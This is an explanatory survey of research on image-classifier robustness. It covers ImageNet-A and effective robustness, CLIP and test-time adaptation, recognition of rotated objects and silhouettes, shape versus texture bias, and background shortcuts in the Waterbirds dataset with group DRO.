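Hendrycks and colleagues searched for failures directly. They downloaded photographs for 200 ImageNet categories from sites such as Flickr and iNaturalist, where users label their own pictures, and ran two versions of ResNet-50 on them. They deleted every photograph that either network recognised in any of ten crops, or for which either gave the correct category a probability above 15%. They also limited how often the same confusion could occur, then picked clear photographs by hand. Of 81,413 dragonfly photographs, 8,925 passed the network filter and 1,452 remained after the limit on repeated confusions. From these they chose 80 by hand. The whole set has 7,500 photographs.

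A newly trained ResNet-50 classified 2.2% of the unusual photographs correctly, while ordinary classifiers get about 90% or more on standard ImageNet photographs of the same 200 categories. The graduate students who built the set scored about 90% on it, by the researchers' own estimate. Networks confused tricycles with bicycles, for example, and relied too much on colour, texture and background. The best method of training on altered images reached only 7.3%. Training on about ten times as many labelled photographs raised a ResNet-50 to 11.4%, and a vision transformer called DeiT-base reached 28.2%.

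Filtering a test set to keep only the photographs that one network gets wrong makes that network look worse than equally accurate ones. Suppose networks A and B each recognise 800 of 1,000 photographs, and 120 of their 200 mistakes are on the same photographs. If a tester keeps only the 200 photographs that A got wrong, A scores 0% and B scores 40%.

Taori and colleagues found this distortion in their results for ImageNet-A. Models less accurate than ResNet-50 on ImageNet scored close to chance (0.5%). Among more accurate models, each extra point on ImageNet came with at least eight on ImageNet-A. On test sets made without such filtering, the initial drop was smaller, but later models recovered it slowly. Part of a fast rise on a filtered test therefore comes from the filter, which also matters for recent tests filtered against multimodal models.

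### Effective robustness

As with artificial damage, a higher score on ObjectNet may only mean that a model is better in general. Taori and colleagues give the example of one model that falls from 80% on the standard test to 75% on a shifted one, and another that falls from 90% to 76%. The second model scores higher on the shifted test but loses 14 points, while the first loses five.

To separate the two effects, they plotted the standard and shifted scores of 78 models with ordinary ImageNet training and fitted a line through them. The line predicts the shifted score of an ordinary model from its standard score. Effective robustness is how far a model lies above the line:

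effective robustness = accuracy on the shifted test − accuracy predicted from the standard test

Recht and colleagues' linear fit predicts a model's ImageNetV2 score by multiplying its ImageNet score by 1.11 and subtracting 20.2. ResNet-152 scores 78.3% on ImageNet, so its predicted ImageNetV2 score is 66.7%. It scored 67.0%, so its effective robustness, the gap between the actual and predicted scores, is 0.3 points, or practically none.

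Most methods meant to make models robust also gave effective robustness near zero on the new photographs. Some raised it only by lowering accuracy elsewhere. For instance, networks trained to resist deliberate attacks were 6.7 points above the line on one test with neighbouring video frames, but those built on ResNet-50 were on average 8.5 points less accurate than the same network without that training. The main exception was training on much larger and more varied datasets, and even that added only about one to two points on ImageNetV2.

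The gains were larger on ImageNet-R, a 2020 dataset of paintings, sculptures and other renditions of objects from 200 ImageNet categories. Training on more data put models up to 29.1 points above the line on this set. The combination of DeepAugment and AugMix, which had done well on artificial damage, gave 11.2 points.

### CLIP and the explanations for its robustness

CLIP, the model trained on web images and their captions, broke this pattern in 2021. Radford and colleagues compared their largest version, without any training on ImageNet's labels, with a ResNet-101 that had exactly the same ImageNet score. Accuracy in percent was:

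| Test | ResNet-101 | CLIP |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 76.2 | 76.2 |
| ImageNetV2 | 64.3 | 70.1 |
| ObjectNet | 32.6 | 72.3 |
| ImageNet-R | 37.7 | 88.9 |
| ImageNet-A | 2.7 | 77.1 |

CLIP's lead over ResNet-101 on ImageNet-A is inflated, because ResNet-101 is a deeper version of the network used to filter that dataset's images. ObjectNet and ImageNet-R had no such filter, and CLIP still led by 40 points on the first and 51 on the second. On ImageNetV2, CLIP was nearly six points above Recht and colleagues' line.

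One reason may be that CLIP was not trained on ImageNet. A ResNet-101 trained on ImageNet's photographs learns patterns specific to them, which help only on the standard test. This difference would explain why CLIP's accuracy drops only slightly between tests, but CLIP must still have learned from its own data how to recognise a sculpture of a dog or an overturned chair.

More training images alone don't explain it. When Taori and colleagues trained networks on as little as a thirty-second of ImageNet, or on fewer categories, accuracy fell but the networks stayed on the same line. A ResNet-101 trained on 300 million images was slightly below the line. The researchers suggest that the variety or quality of the labels may matter, though they did not test this separately.

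The other candidate explanation is similarity between training and test images. CLIP's web images probably included sketches, sculptures and overturned chairs, just as the images in LAION, a public web collection, include blur and noise. Mayilvahanan and colleagues tested this explanation in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* In their main experiment, they removed images from LAION until the rest were no more similar to the test sets than ImageNet's training photographs are, then retrained CLIP from scratch. Accuracy fell on some of the test sets but remained high overall, so close matches between training and test images can't be the main explanation.

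They also removed the images least similar to the test sets, and the remaining quarter of the collection trained CLIP to the same accuracy on those tests as the whole, so similarity clearly helps. The main experiment removed only close matches to individual test images, not whole styles, so the collection may still have contained thousands of other sketches. The result fits the view that variety in the training data makes CLIP robust, but part of that variety may be images of the same kinds as those in the tests. The best web-trained models also did well on LAION-C, a stricter test of unfamiliar images.

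### Fine-tuning and averaging weights

Developers often fine-tune CLIP, meaning they train it further on labelled photographs of the categories they need. This raises accuracy on similar photographs but can lower it on others. When Radford and colleagues fitted a new final layer to ImageNet's labels, CLIP's ImageNet score rose by 9.2 points, but its average on the shifted tests fell slightly. The likely reason is that the loss counts only errors on the new training photographs, so the model can lose abilities they don't require without being penalized.

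Wortsman and colleagues (2022) recovered some of the loss by averaging, as Roschkowski (2025), in *Improving Robustness of Foundation Models in Domain Adaptation with Soup-Adapters*, recounts. They took each weight of the original CLIP and the same weight after fine-tuning, and used a value in between:

new weight = (1 − α) × original weight + α × fine-tuned weight

With α = 0.5, a weight that fine-tuning had moved from 0.40 to 0.60 becomes 0.50. The resulting single network takes no longer to run and keeps a good part of both abilities. Averaging makes sense because the fine-tuned network began as a copy of the original, so each weight still has roughly the same role in both. In related work, the same researchers fine-tuned CLIP several times with different training settings and averaged the weights of all the resulting networks, which also improved robustness.

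Roschkowski applies the idea to adapters, small networks that developers add to CLIP and train without changing CLIP itself. Averaging the outputs of several adapters gave higher accuracy under distribution shift than any single adapter.

A third approach adjusts CLIP during use, without any labels. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *What Drives Test-Time Adaptation for CLIP?*, compared more than 20 such methods on a base-size CLIP model. Many of them make dozens of altered copies of a test image, keep those on which the model is most confident, and make a small adjustment that increases its confidence further. Accuracy in percent for the unadjusted model and for TPS, the method with the best average on these shifts, was:

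| Test | CLIP | CLIP with TPS |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 66.7 | 70.3 |
| ImageNetV2 | 60.9 | 64.0 |
| ImageNet-A | 47.9 | 58.4 |
| ImageNet-R | 74.0 | 79.3 |

For the unadjusted model, the line for ImageNetV2 predicts 53.9% accuracy, so the model's effective robustness is 7.0 points. With TPS, the prediction rises to 57.8% and effective robustness falls to 6.2 points. On this test, TPS made CLIP more accurate in general but not more robust. Using more altered copies helped more than adjusting the model more strongly. No method was best on every test. One method raised the ImageNet-A score to 53.1% but lowered accuracy on artificially damaged images from 25.5% to 4.5%.

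### Objects in unusual poses

ObjectNet changes the pose, the room and the camera angle together. With a 3D model, researchers can turn an object and leave everything else the same. *Objaverse* (2022), a large collection of such models, includes a test with 12 random views of each object on a plain background. A ResNet-50 classifier named the object correctly in 21.4% of the views, but it recognised 43.9% of the objects in at least one view. The paper uses the higher figure as a stand-in for performance in a normal pose, which overstates the effect of rotation because a classifier with 12 attempts will sometimes be right by luck.

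Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues (2024), in *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses*, compared each object upright and rotated, and tested people as well. They made 147 pictures of 51 objects without a background. For each picture, the viewer chose between the right name and a wrong one, so guessing would give 50%. Twelve people saw each picture for 40 milliseconds and twelve for 150, followed at once by a flickering pattern that interrupts further processing in the brain. They then saw the same pictures again without a time limit. Accuracy in percent was:

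| Viewer | Upright | Rotated |
|---|---|---|
| People, no time limit | 98.0 | 98.9 |
| People, 150 ms | 98.0 | 88.4 |
| People, 40 ms | 90.2 | 69.8 |
| Five image classifiers, average | 99.6 | 67.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94.1 | 62.5 |
| GPT-4o | 100 | 84.8 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 100 | 97.7 |

Rotation made no difference to people who could look for as long as they liked, which was two seconds on average. When people saw a picture for only 40 milliseconds, they did about as badly as the classifiers. The brain seems to need extra steps to recognise a rotated object, but the experiment can't show what they are. People may need to gather more evidence, or later stages of the visual system may send information back to earlier ones. The classifiers process each picture in a single pass and cannot use extra time.

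The classifiers scored about the same as people who saw each picture for 40 milliseconds, but they tended to fail on the same pictures as one another and less often on the ones those people got wrong. All five mistook a rotated stretcher for a matchstick, perhaps because of its thin legs, while most people recognised it from its overall structure.

Ollikka and colleagues used the network EfficientNet to choose the rotations, and it had failed on 45 of the 96 rotated pictures. The five classifiers averaged 54.2% on those 45 and 80.0% on the others. People with unlimited time did equally well on both groups, so this selection widened the gap between people and the classifiers but did not create it.

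Gemini 1.5's success is harder to explain. Multimodal models receive the two names together with the picture and might check which one fits, as people can. But GPT-4o also received both names and scored 13 points lower, so something else, possibly the training data, must contribute. Developers have since replaced all of these multimodal models.

### Predicting a classifier's confident errors

A system that can't avoid an error may still be able to flag it. A confidence threshold catches doubtful answers but misses wrong answers given with high confidence. *A Canary in the Neural Mine* (Shin and Kim, 2026) adds a second check, CANARY, which needs no further training of the network.

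Just before its output, a classifier represents each photograph as a list of numbers, 768 in a standard vision transformer. Most of the differences that separate categories lie along a limited number of directions in these lists, and the classifier's confidence already reflects them. CANARY removes the 512 directions with the most variation, then measures the distance from the photograph's remainder to the hundredth-nearest remainder among correctly classified training photographs in the predicted category. If the classifier labels a photograph "teapot" but the photograph's remainder is far from those of other teapots, the label is suspect.

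CANARY converts the confidence and the distance into values between 0 and 1 by comparing them with those of correctly classified validation photographs. Low values are unusual for a correct answer. It then combines them:

score = w × ln(confidence value) + (1 − w) × ln(typicality value)

Suppose w is 0.9 and two photographs both have a confidence value of 0.40, but their typicality values are 0.60 and 0.02. Their scores are −0.88 and −1.22, so the system would reject the less typical photograph first.

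Shin and Kim tested five networks on ImageNet-A, ImageNet-R and the 75 kinds and strengths of damage in ImageNet-C, 385 combinations in all. By their main measure, CANARY ranked answers at least as well as confidence alone in 382 of them, but the average improvement was small. EfficientNet-B4's confidence ranked a random right answer above a random wrong one 83.2% of the time, and CANARY raised this to 84.1%. For a vision transformer whose confidence was already more reliable, the figure rose only from 85.4% to 85.5%. Gains were largest on natural photographs and renditions, including ObjectNet, which they had kept aside as an extra check. CANARY cannot catch a photograph that looks entirely typical of the wrong category.

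### Scores and dates

ResNet-50 first scored 2.2% on ImageNet-A in 2019, and humans would score an estimated 90% or so. CLIP reached 77.1% in 2021, closing 85% of that gap in two years. Much of that speed is due to the dataset's filter, which kept images that ResNet-50 misclassified and so lowered the starting score. Huang and colleagues measured 58.4% in 2026, but they tested a much smaller CLIP model, so their result doesn't represent the best current performance, and at least 85% of the gap has been closed.

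The most accurate model of 2019 scored 10.7 points lower on ImageNetV2 than on ImageNet. In 2026, the base-size CLIP model scored 5.9 points lower, while people score almost the same on both. On ObjectNet, ResNet-101 scored 32.6% and CLIP 72.3% in a 2021 comparison. TechTalks' *Why computer vision algorithms need new benchmarks* (2019) reports that people generally have no problem with ObjectNet's objects, but this is too vague to serve as a human baseline.

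In the 2024 comparison, the best of the five classifiers scored 70.1% on rotated objects, Gemini 1.5 Flash scored 97.7% and people scored 98.9%. Gemini's score is 96% of the way from that classifier's score to people's. Like LAION-C, the comparison doesn't give a yearly rate of improvement.

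## Recognising an object by its shape alone

The image classifiers that mistook a rotated stretcher for a matchstick seem to have missed how its parts fit together. People can name most familiar objects from a black silhouette or a few lines in a cartoon. Researchers have tested whether networks can do the same, and the results seem to conflict. On the most popular measure, some models now favour shape as strongly as people do. In a study from September 2026, people outperformed more than 200 networks at recognising silhouettes.

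### The cue-conflict experiment

In an ordinary photograph, a cat has both the outline and the fur of a cat, so a classifier can use either cue to get the right answer. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (2018), Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues separated the cues by making pictures with the shape of one object and the texture of another. The best-known example is a cat's outline filled with elephant skin. A standard ResNet-50 gave "Indian elephant" the highest probability (63.9%), followed by the indri, a kind of lemur (26.4%), and the black swan (9.6%).

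They made these cue-conflict images with a technique called style transfer, which uses a trained network to describe a photograph in two ways. The network's activation maps record where each visual pattern occurs, which preserves the layout. The correlations between maps describe texture by recording which patterns tend to occur together, regardless of their position. A program then adjusts the pixels of a new image until its maps resemble those of the cat and its correlations resemble those of the elephant skin.

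The full set has 1,280 images from 16 categories. Quanta Magazine's *Where We See Shapes, AI Sees Textures* describes a bear made of aluminium cans and an aeroplane filled with clock faces. People saw each image for a fifth of a second and then chose one of the 16 categories. Shape bias is the share of shape answers among all answers that match one of the two cues:

shape bias = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers)

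If a network names the shape in 200 images, the texture in 600 and something else in 400, its shape bias is 200/800, or 25%. People had a shape bias of 95.9%, compared with 42.9% for AlexNet, 31.2% for GoogLeNet, 22.1% for ResNet-50 and 17.2% for VGG-16, another convolutional network. AlexNet was the least accurate of the four networks on ordinary photographs, so better classification had not brought a stronger preference for shape.

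Texture is enough to classify most ImageNet photographs. *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet* (Brendel and Bethge, 2019) introduced BagNet, a network that examines small squares of a photograph separately and adds up the evidence, ignoring where each square was. With squares 33 pixels wide, its five best guesses included the right category for 87.6% of the photographs. A network can therefore reach a low loss on ImageNet without representing how the parts of an object are arranged.

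*Signal Strength and Noise Drive Feature Preference in CNN Image Classifiers* (2022) argues that the cue-conflict images contain much more texture than shape, partly because the texture also covers the background. When the researchers made the background white and then gradually restored it, ResNet-50's preference for texture rose in proportion. It also rose with the object's size. Texture fills an area while shape depends on an outline, and doubling a circle's width doubles its outline but quadruples its area. The exact percentages for networks therefore depend on how the images were made. But people almost always named the shape in the same images, so the excess of texture can't explain why people and networks differ.

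### The rise of shape bias

Geirhos and colleagues showed that a network's shape bias depends on its training. They repainted ImageNet's photographs in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, which made texture useless for predicting the category. A ResNet-50 trained on these pictures had a shape bias of 81%, although its design was unchanged.

Less drastic changes help too. *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) found that the usual tight cropping of training photographs encourages texture bias, probably because it often cuts off an object's outline but keeps its surface. With looser crops and some added blur, noise and colour distortion, networks classified most cue-conflict images by shape. These changes had a much larger effect than the choice of architecture.

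Shape bias also rose in larger models. *Scaling Vision Transformers to 22 Billion Parameters* (Dehghani and colleagues, 2023) reported a shape bias of 87% for ViT-22B, a vision transformer trained on a private collection of billions of images. *Intriguing properties of generative classifiers* (Jaini and colleagues, 2023) reported 99% for Imagen, Google's image generator. To use Imagen as a classifier, Jaini and colleagues added noise to a picture and checked which category's name helped the model remove the noise most accurately.

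In *Are Vision Language Models Texture or Shape Biased and Can We Steer Them?*, Gavrikov and colleagues (2024) moved the shape bias of multimodal language models between 49% and 72% by changing only the wording of the prompt. So the visual information these models receive contains both shape and texture, and the instructions affect which one determines the answer.

### A preference for shape is not skill with shape

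Imagen's shape bias of 99% is above the human figure, but this doesn't mean that it recognises shapes better than people, because shape bias leaves out every answer that matches neither the shape nor the texture. If a model is shown 1,000 pictures and names the shape in nine, the texture in one and neither in the other 990, its shape bias is 90%.

In *Deep convolutional networks do not classify based on global object shape* (2018), Baker, Lu and colleagues filled 40 silhouettes with the textures of other objects, such as a teapot with the surface of a golf ball, and showed them to VGG-19. The network's first choice was the shape in five pictures and the texture in four. Shape bias counts only those nine pictures, so it comes to 56%, even though the network named the shape in only one picture out of eight. On average, the right shape ranked 209th among the network's 1,000 categories, while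 people named all the shapes easily.

*Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) adds that shape bias is a ratio, so it measures a model's use of shape only relative to its use of texture. A model could be good at recognising both, as people are, and its shape bias would still fall if it became better at recognising textures.

A higher shape bias may not cause the benefits that come with it. The ResNet-50 trained on repainted photographs also coped better with damaged images, which Geirhos and colleagues credited to its use of shape. Mummadi and colleagues (2021) concluded in *Does enhanced shape bias improve neural network robustness to common corruptions?* that the improvement came from the varied styles in the training pictures and that the higher shape bias was only a by-product.

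### Local contours and whole shapes

Shape has two components. One is the form of each short stretch of contour, such as the curve of a cup's handle. The other is configural shape, the arrangement of the parts. A network could answer "cat" because of a pointed ear, without using the ear's position on the head.

Baker and colleagues showed VGG-19 the same 40 shapes in several forms to find out which component networks use. The table shows how many shapes in each form had the correct name among VGG-19's top five predictions.

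| Form of the picture | Correct out of 40 |
|---|---|
| Black silhouette on white | 20 |
| Red silhouette on white | 9 |
| Silhouette filled with another object's texture | 8 |
| White silhouette on black | 7 |
| Outline only | 3 |

All five forms contain the same shape, and people recognise it in each. The network's score fell by more than half when only the colour changed. It recognised a cannon in black, for example, but listed "fire engine" among its guesses when the cannon was red. The network may have done best on black silhouettes because they look like photographs taken against a bright light.

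The wrong answers suggested that the network was responding to short stretches of contour. It labelled a bear drawn mostly with straight lines as a warplane, a stretcher or a studio couch, all of which have straight edges. The network did better with manufactured objects (13 of 20) than with animals (7 of 20). Many tools and instruments have a distinctive part, such as the head of a hammer, while four-legged animals differ more in their proportions.

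Baker and colleagues then rearranged the parts of six silhouettes that the network had recognised, which kept most of the local contours but destroyed the overall shape. Ten students who saw these scrambled figures among 24 intact ones identified only 28% of the scrambled ones. VGG-19's five best guesses still included the right name for five of the six, and "sweatshirt" for the sixth, a shirt. When the researchers instead changed the small-scale contours but kept the overall shape, people had no difficulty and the network failed.

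Keeping the right label after scrambling shows that the label hardly depended on how the parts were arranged. However, the test was very small, and it allowed the network five guesses while each student wrote down one answer.

Baker and Elder (2022) used a subtler change in *Deep learning models fail to capture the configural nature of human shape perception*. They cut animal silhouettes in two, flipped one half from left to right and joined the halves again. The result is a single connected figure with nearly all its original contours, but its parts no longer face the same way. People recognised fewer of the rearranged animals than of the normal ones, whereas the networks did about equally well on both. Several changes to training and design meant to make networks more like the brain did not remove this difference between networks and people.

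Even direct training on simple shapes had a limited effect. In *Local features and global shape information in object classification*, Baker, Lu and colleagues retrained three networks to tell circles from squares, then tested them on squares built from small curves and circles built from small corners. The networks classified these shapes by their pieces, labelling a square made of curves as a circle. Training with many kinds of pieces made them classify by overall shape much more often, but further tests showed that they were still insensitive to how the pieces were arranged.

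*Qualitative similarities and differences in visual object representations* (2021) looked for another sign of whole-shape processing. People usually notice a difference in a figure's overall form more readily than a difference in the small elements that make it up. Networks trained to recognise objects did not show this tendency. The paper calls this surprising, because units in a network's later layers receive information from the entire image.

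### Some newer models do use arrangement

The evidence so far comes mainly from convolutional networks trained on ImageNet. *Visual Anagrams* tests 86 models, including vision transformers, on pairs of pictures in which the same pieces are arranged to form different objects. A model that only adds up local evidence gives the same answer to both pictures, so it can be right about at most one. The Configural Shape Score counts a pair as correct only if the model recognises both.

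Scores varied widely. BagNet, which ignores the positions of its squares, scored no better than chance, as it should if the test works. The best models were transformers trained either without labels or on captioned images, such as DINOv2, SigLIP 2 and EVA-CLIP. Their performance collapsed when distant patches could not exchange information, which is good evidence that they use the arrangement of parts across the picture. The 2018 conclusion that deep networks have no access to global shape is therefore too strong for current models, though it may well hold for the networks it was based on.

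A network with a strong shape bias can't necessarily recognise an object by its shape alone. Doshi, Fel and colleagues (2025) note in *Towards Holistic Vision in Deep Neural Networks* that even these networks struggle to combine parts into a whole.

### The 2026 comparisons with people

Mugihiko Kato, Biyu He and colleagues at New York University published the largest comparison so far of people and networks on silhouettes in the journal *iScience* on 17 September 2026. The Swiss newspaper Südostschweiz describes the experiment in *KI hat gravierende Schwächen beim Erkennen von Formen* (2026). The researchers altered 240 pictures from 48 everyday categories and showed them to people and to more than 200 networks with different designs and training. Some pictures were black silhouettes with no inner detail. Others showed only a texture, such as fur, with no recognisable outline. In a third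 kind, many small copies of an object filled the picture, which kept the inner details but removed the usual large outline.

This design avoids the main weakness of cue-conflict images because each picture contains only one cue. The network has no rival cue to choose, so a wrong answer counts against it. Networks did consistently worse than people when only the silhouette was available, and none reproduced the human pattern of results across all the conditions. Some errors were far from the right answer. Rhein-Zeitung's *KI hat gravierende Schwächen beim Erkennen von Formen* (2026) mentions cats labelled "crossword puzzle".

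Voss (2026), in *200 AI Models Share One Surprising Blind Spot*, presents the gap as a structural problem that more data would not solve. Comparing finished networks can't establish that. The comparison shows that the weakness is common among the designs and training methods tested, but finding out whether the data or the design is responsible would require changing the data while keeping the design fixed. The silhouettes may also be difficult both because the network has to rely on shape and because a uniform surface can mislead it even when the outline is clear, as VGG-19's trouble with red and white figures shows.

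*Contour integration in humans and CNNs* (Herzog, Lonnqvist and colleagues, 2026) tested 50 people and 1,038 networks on objects from 12 categories, including bananas and shovels. Each outline was broken into short line segments or dots, so that a viewer had to join the pieces mentally, a process called contour integration. People first saw very sparse versions, then progressively fuller ones. Their accuracy ranged from about 20% to 80%, depending on how much of the outline remained. At every level of completeness, most networks scored only slightly above chance, which is 8.3% with 12 categories.

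People and networks all recognised the objects perfectly in the original colour photographs, but some networks had trouble even with complete outlines. People and some of the networks did better with line segments than with dots, which do not indicate the direction of the contour. Herzog and colleagues conclude that networks can recognise objects without integrating contours, and they ask whether the two abilities are separate in people as well.

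### Why models can still match people on damaged photographs

These results seem to contradict those from LAION-C, where the best models matched or beat people at recognising objects in distorted photographs. The results differ because a photograph covered with stickers or geometric shapes still shows patches of the original surface, colour and background, while a silhouette shows none. A network can combine these patches even if it cannot make out the object's overall form.

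The results across LAION-C's distortions fit this explanation. The best person outperformed every model on Mosaic, which destroys the object's texture but keeps its rough layout, and people also did better than the models at the strongest setting of Vertical Lines. The models had their largest leads on distortions that leave much of the original surface visible. This is only indirect support, because LAION-C wasn't designed to separate shape from texture. The low error consistency between people and models also fits, since observers who rely on different cues tend to fail on different pictures.

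A classifier with better average accuracy than people on damaged photographs may still be worse than them at recognising a person or vehicle seen against the light.

### New architectures or different training

Researchers disagree about the remedy. In *CNNs Don't See Shape*, a position paper at the machine learning conference ICML, Kayyam (2026) argues that purely feed-forward convolutional networks will remain biased towards texture however much data or augmentation they receive. These networks pass information through their layers once, from first to last. Kayyam attributes the bias to this architecture and calls for designs that combine information across the whole image and represent relations between parts.

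The design of convolutional networks and the images they are trained on could plausibly explain this. The first filters cover small areas, and many networks, including ResNet-50, average the final maps over all positions before choosing a category, which preserves how strongly a pattern occurred but not where. Later filters cover large areas and could detect a particular arrangement, but BagNet's accuracy shows that classifying ImageNet images hardly requires it. The retraining experiments with circles and squares also support Kayyam, as does a comparison on clouds of points taken from the surfaces of three-dimensional objects. In that study, described in Santa Fe Institute's *Do deep learning models recognize 3D shapes in the same way humans* (2026), Shuhao Fu and colleagues thinned out the points, distorted the local geometry and scrambled the parts. A transformer model resembled people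 more closely than a convolutional one did.

The evidence against Kayyam is strongest on texture bias. Training on repainted photographs gave ResNet-50 a strong shape bias with no change in architecture, and *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias* found that convolutional networks learn to classify by shape at least as easily as by texture when the training images require it. However, both results concern whether networks use shape or texture, not whether they register how an object's parts are arranged.

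Doshi (2025) addresses that question more closely, using AlexNet. The standard network could not integrate contours, but after fine-tuning on displays of small edge elements, it could detect the ones that lined up to form a curve. This worked best in networks whose filters cover gradually larger areas from layer to layer, and training on gentle curves produced the most human-like results. Many neuroscientists had thought the task requires recurrence, in which later stages send information back to earlier ones. In the Kempner Institute's *AI Vision Models Can Mimic a Key Step*, Doshi says recurrence may still matter but that "feedforward computations can go further than we thought". Joining edges into a curve is only one step towards recognising an animal from its outline, so the result narrows Kayyam's claim without refuting it.

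Training data can affect how well a network recognises faces by shape. Lee, Ying and colleagues (2026) found in *Efficient task generalization and humanlike face perception* that networks fine-tuned on photographs of faces could hardly recognise faces from their geometry alone, while networks fine-tuned on textureless faces readily recognised textured ones. A network trained on photographs can rely on skin and colouring, but one trained on textureless faces has to use geometry, which also helps it recognise textured faces.

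Training that imitates infant development applies a similar idea to ordinary photographs. Newborns see blurred, low-contrast images with little colour, and their vision improves over years. In *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust, shape-based AI vision*, Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025) changed the sharpness, contrast and colour of training images to follow a similar course. The early images contain little fine texture, so the network has to learn from their coarse layout. The resulting networks relied much more on shape, recognised abstract shapes better and coped better with image damage. This method needs fewer resources than building a larger model. But a higher shape bias doesn't show that a network would also pass Baker and Elder's separate tests of arrangement.

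In multi-view training, the network learns from sequences of images showing a scene from different positions, together with information about how the viewpoint moved, rather than from separate labelled photographs. Texture alone is a poor guide to how these views fit together, and the scene's three-dimensional form is a much better one. A silhouette omits much of this form. *Three-dimensional shape cues affect human and artificial recognition systems differently* (2026) points out that inner contours, shading and shadows on the object also convey shape, especially from unusual viewpoints.

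Networks trained on multiple views have now matched the accuracy of 350 people on MOCHI, a test of three-dimensional shape (bonnen, Malik and Kanazawa, 2026, *Human-level 3D shape perception emerges from multi-view learning*). In each trial, the viewer sees several pictures and has to pick the one that shows a different object from the rest. Standard vision models had been far behind people on this task, but the multi-view networks caught up without being trained on it. Measurements from inside the networks also predicted which trials people would get wrong and how long they would take.

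This is the strongest evidence that a remedy can close a gap in shape perception, but it concerns a different ability from the one in the *iScience* study. MOCHI's viewers compare pictures in front of them and never have to name anything. The multi-view networks are also a new class of model, so the comparison does not separate the effect of their training data from the effect of their design.

ShapeY (2026), a test whose first version dates from 2021, measures how well a network's representation separates shapes. It uses grey images of 200 three-dimensional objects from many viewpoints. For each view, the test finds the image that the network represents most similarly and checks whether it shows the same object. Views from similar angles don't count, so a correct match has to span a chosen amount of rotation. In the 2021 results, ResNet-50 matched the wrong object 45% of the time when the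 views differed by 27 degrees of pitch (forward or backward tilt). The test needs neither category names nor further training, so it can directly compare a multi-view network with an ordinary classifier.

### Scores and dates

On cue-conflict images, ResNet-50 had a shape bias of 22.1% in 2018, compared with 95.9% for people. ViT-22B reached 87% in 2023, closing 88% of the gap, and Imagen reached 99% the same year, exceeding the human figure. Shape bias measures a preference for shape over texture, so these results don't show how much of the gap in accuracy has closed.

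In 2018, VGG-19 identified 20 of 40 silhouettes within five guesses, and people recognised the same pictures easily. People were still ahead on silhouettes in September 2026, but that test used different pictures, so the two results don't show how much of the gap has closed. On broken outlines, people scored between about 20% and 80% in May 2026, while most networks scored just above 8.3%. On MOCHI's three-dimensional shapes, multi-view networks had matched people by May 2026.

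## Relying on the background instead of the object

Photographs usually show things in their ordinary surroundings. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) gives two examples from ImageNet, where most butterflies appear with flowers and most tench, a freshwater fish, appear with a fisherman holding them. A classifier can predict these labels from the flowers or the fisherman without recognising the animal. Such a cue is called a shortcut because it predicts the right label in the training data but is not what makes the label right. Texture can also be a shortcut. Researchers call the link between the cue and the label a spurious correlation.

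### How training rewards a shortcut

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built a dataset called Waterbirds to study the problem under controlled conditions. They cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto pictures of water (oceans and lakes) or land (forests). The classifier only has to decide whether the bird is a waterbird, such as a gull or a mallard, or a landbird. In the training set, 95% of the birds of each kind have the matching background. *ExMap* (2024) lists the numbers of training pictures:

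| | On land | On water |
|---|---|---|
| Landbirds | 3,498 | 184 |
| Waterbirds | 56 | 1,057 |

A rule that ignores the bird and uses only the background is right on 4,555 of the 4,795 pictures, or 95%. Training lowers the average loss, and learning this rule lowers it a lot. A network that gives both labels a probability of 0.5 has a loss of 0.69. If it gives 0.95 to the label that matches the background, its loss is 0.05 on the 4,555 ordinary pictures and 3.0 on the 240 exceptions, an average of 0.20.

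Most of the remaining loss comes from the exceptions. The network could reduce it by learning what waterbirds look like or by memorising the 240 pictures. Sagawa and colleagues trained a ResNet-50, pretrained on ImageNet, until it classified every training picture correctly, including the exceptions. By then the loss is close to zero, so further training has almost nothing left to correct, even if the network memorised the exceptions.

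### Worst-group accuracy

In this research, a group is a combination of a label and a background, so Waterbirds has four. Worst-group accuracy is a model's accuracy in the group where it does worst. The test set shows each kind of bird equally often on both backgrounds, so there are enough pictures to measure accuracy in the rare groups. Sagawa and colleagues weight each group by its share of the training set when they calculate average accuracy.

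Suppose a classifier correctly labels 99% of landbirds on land, 80% of landbirds on water, 60% of waterbirds on land and 96% of waterbirds on water. With the training set's group sizes, it would get 3,463 + 147 + 34 + 1,015 = 4,659 of 4,795 images right. Its average accuracy would be 97.2%, and its worst-group accuracy 60%. If it got every waterbird on land wrong, its average accuracy would fall only to 96.5%.

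These invented figures are close to the real ones. The ResNet-50 that fitted every training picture had an average accuracy of 97.3% on the test set and a worst-group accuracy of 60.0%. After one pass through the training data, its average accuracy was 93.8% and its worst-group accuracy was 6.7%. The network seems to learn to use the background first, and the bird only later and incompletely.

### Giving rare groups more weight

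The simplest remedy is reweighting, in which the training program draws pictures from all four groups equally often, so the 56 waterbirds on land count as much as the 3,498 landbirds on land.

Group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO, changes the goal of training instead. If θ stands for the network's weights and L_g(θ) for its average loss on the training pictures in group g, the method looks for

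θ* = arg min_θ max_g L_g(θ)

which are the weights that make the highest group loss as low as possible. Suppose the loss is 0.02 for landbirds on land, 0.40 for landbirds on water, 0.90 for waterbirds on land and 0.05 for waterbirds on water. The average over all pictures is 0.051. A change to the network would lower the 0.90 to 0.50 but raise the 0.02 to 0.05. Ordinary training would reject it, because the average would rise to 0.069. Group DRO would accept it, because the highest group loss would fall. In practice, the program keeps a weight for each group, increases it while that group's loss is high, and adjusts the network in proportion.

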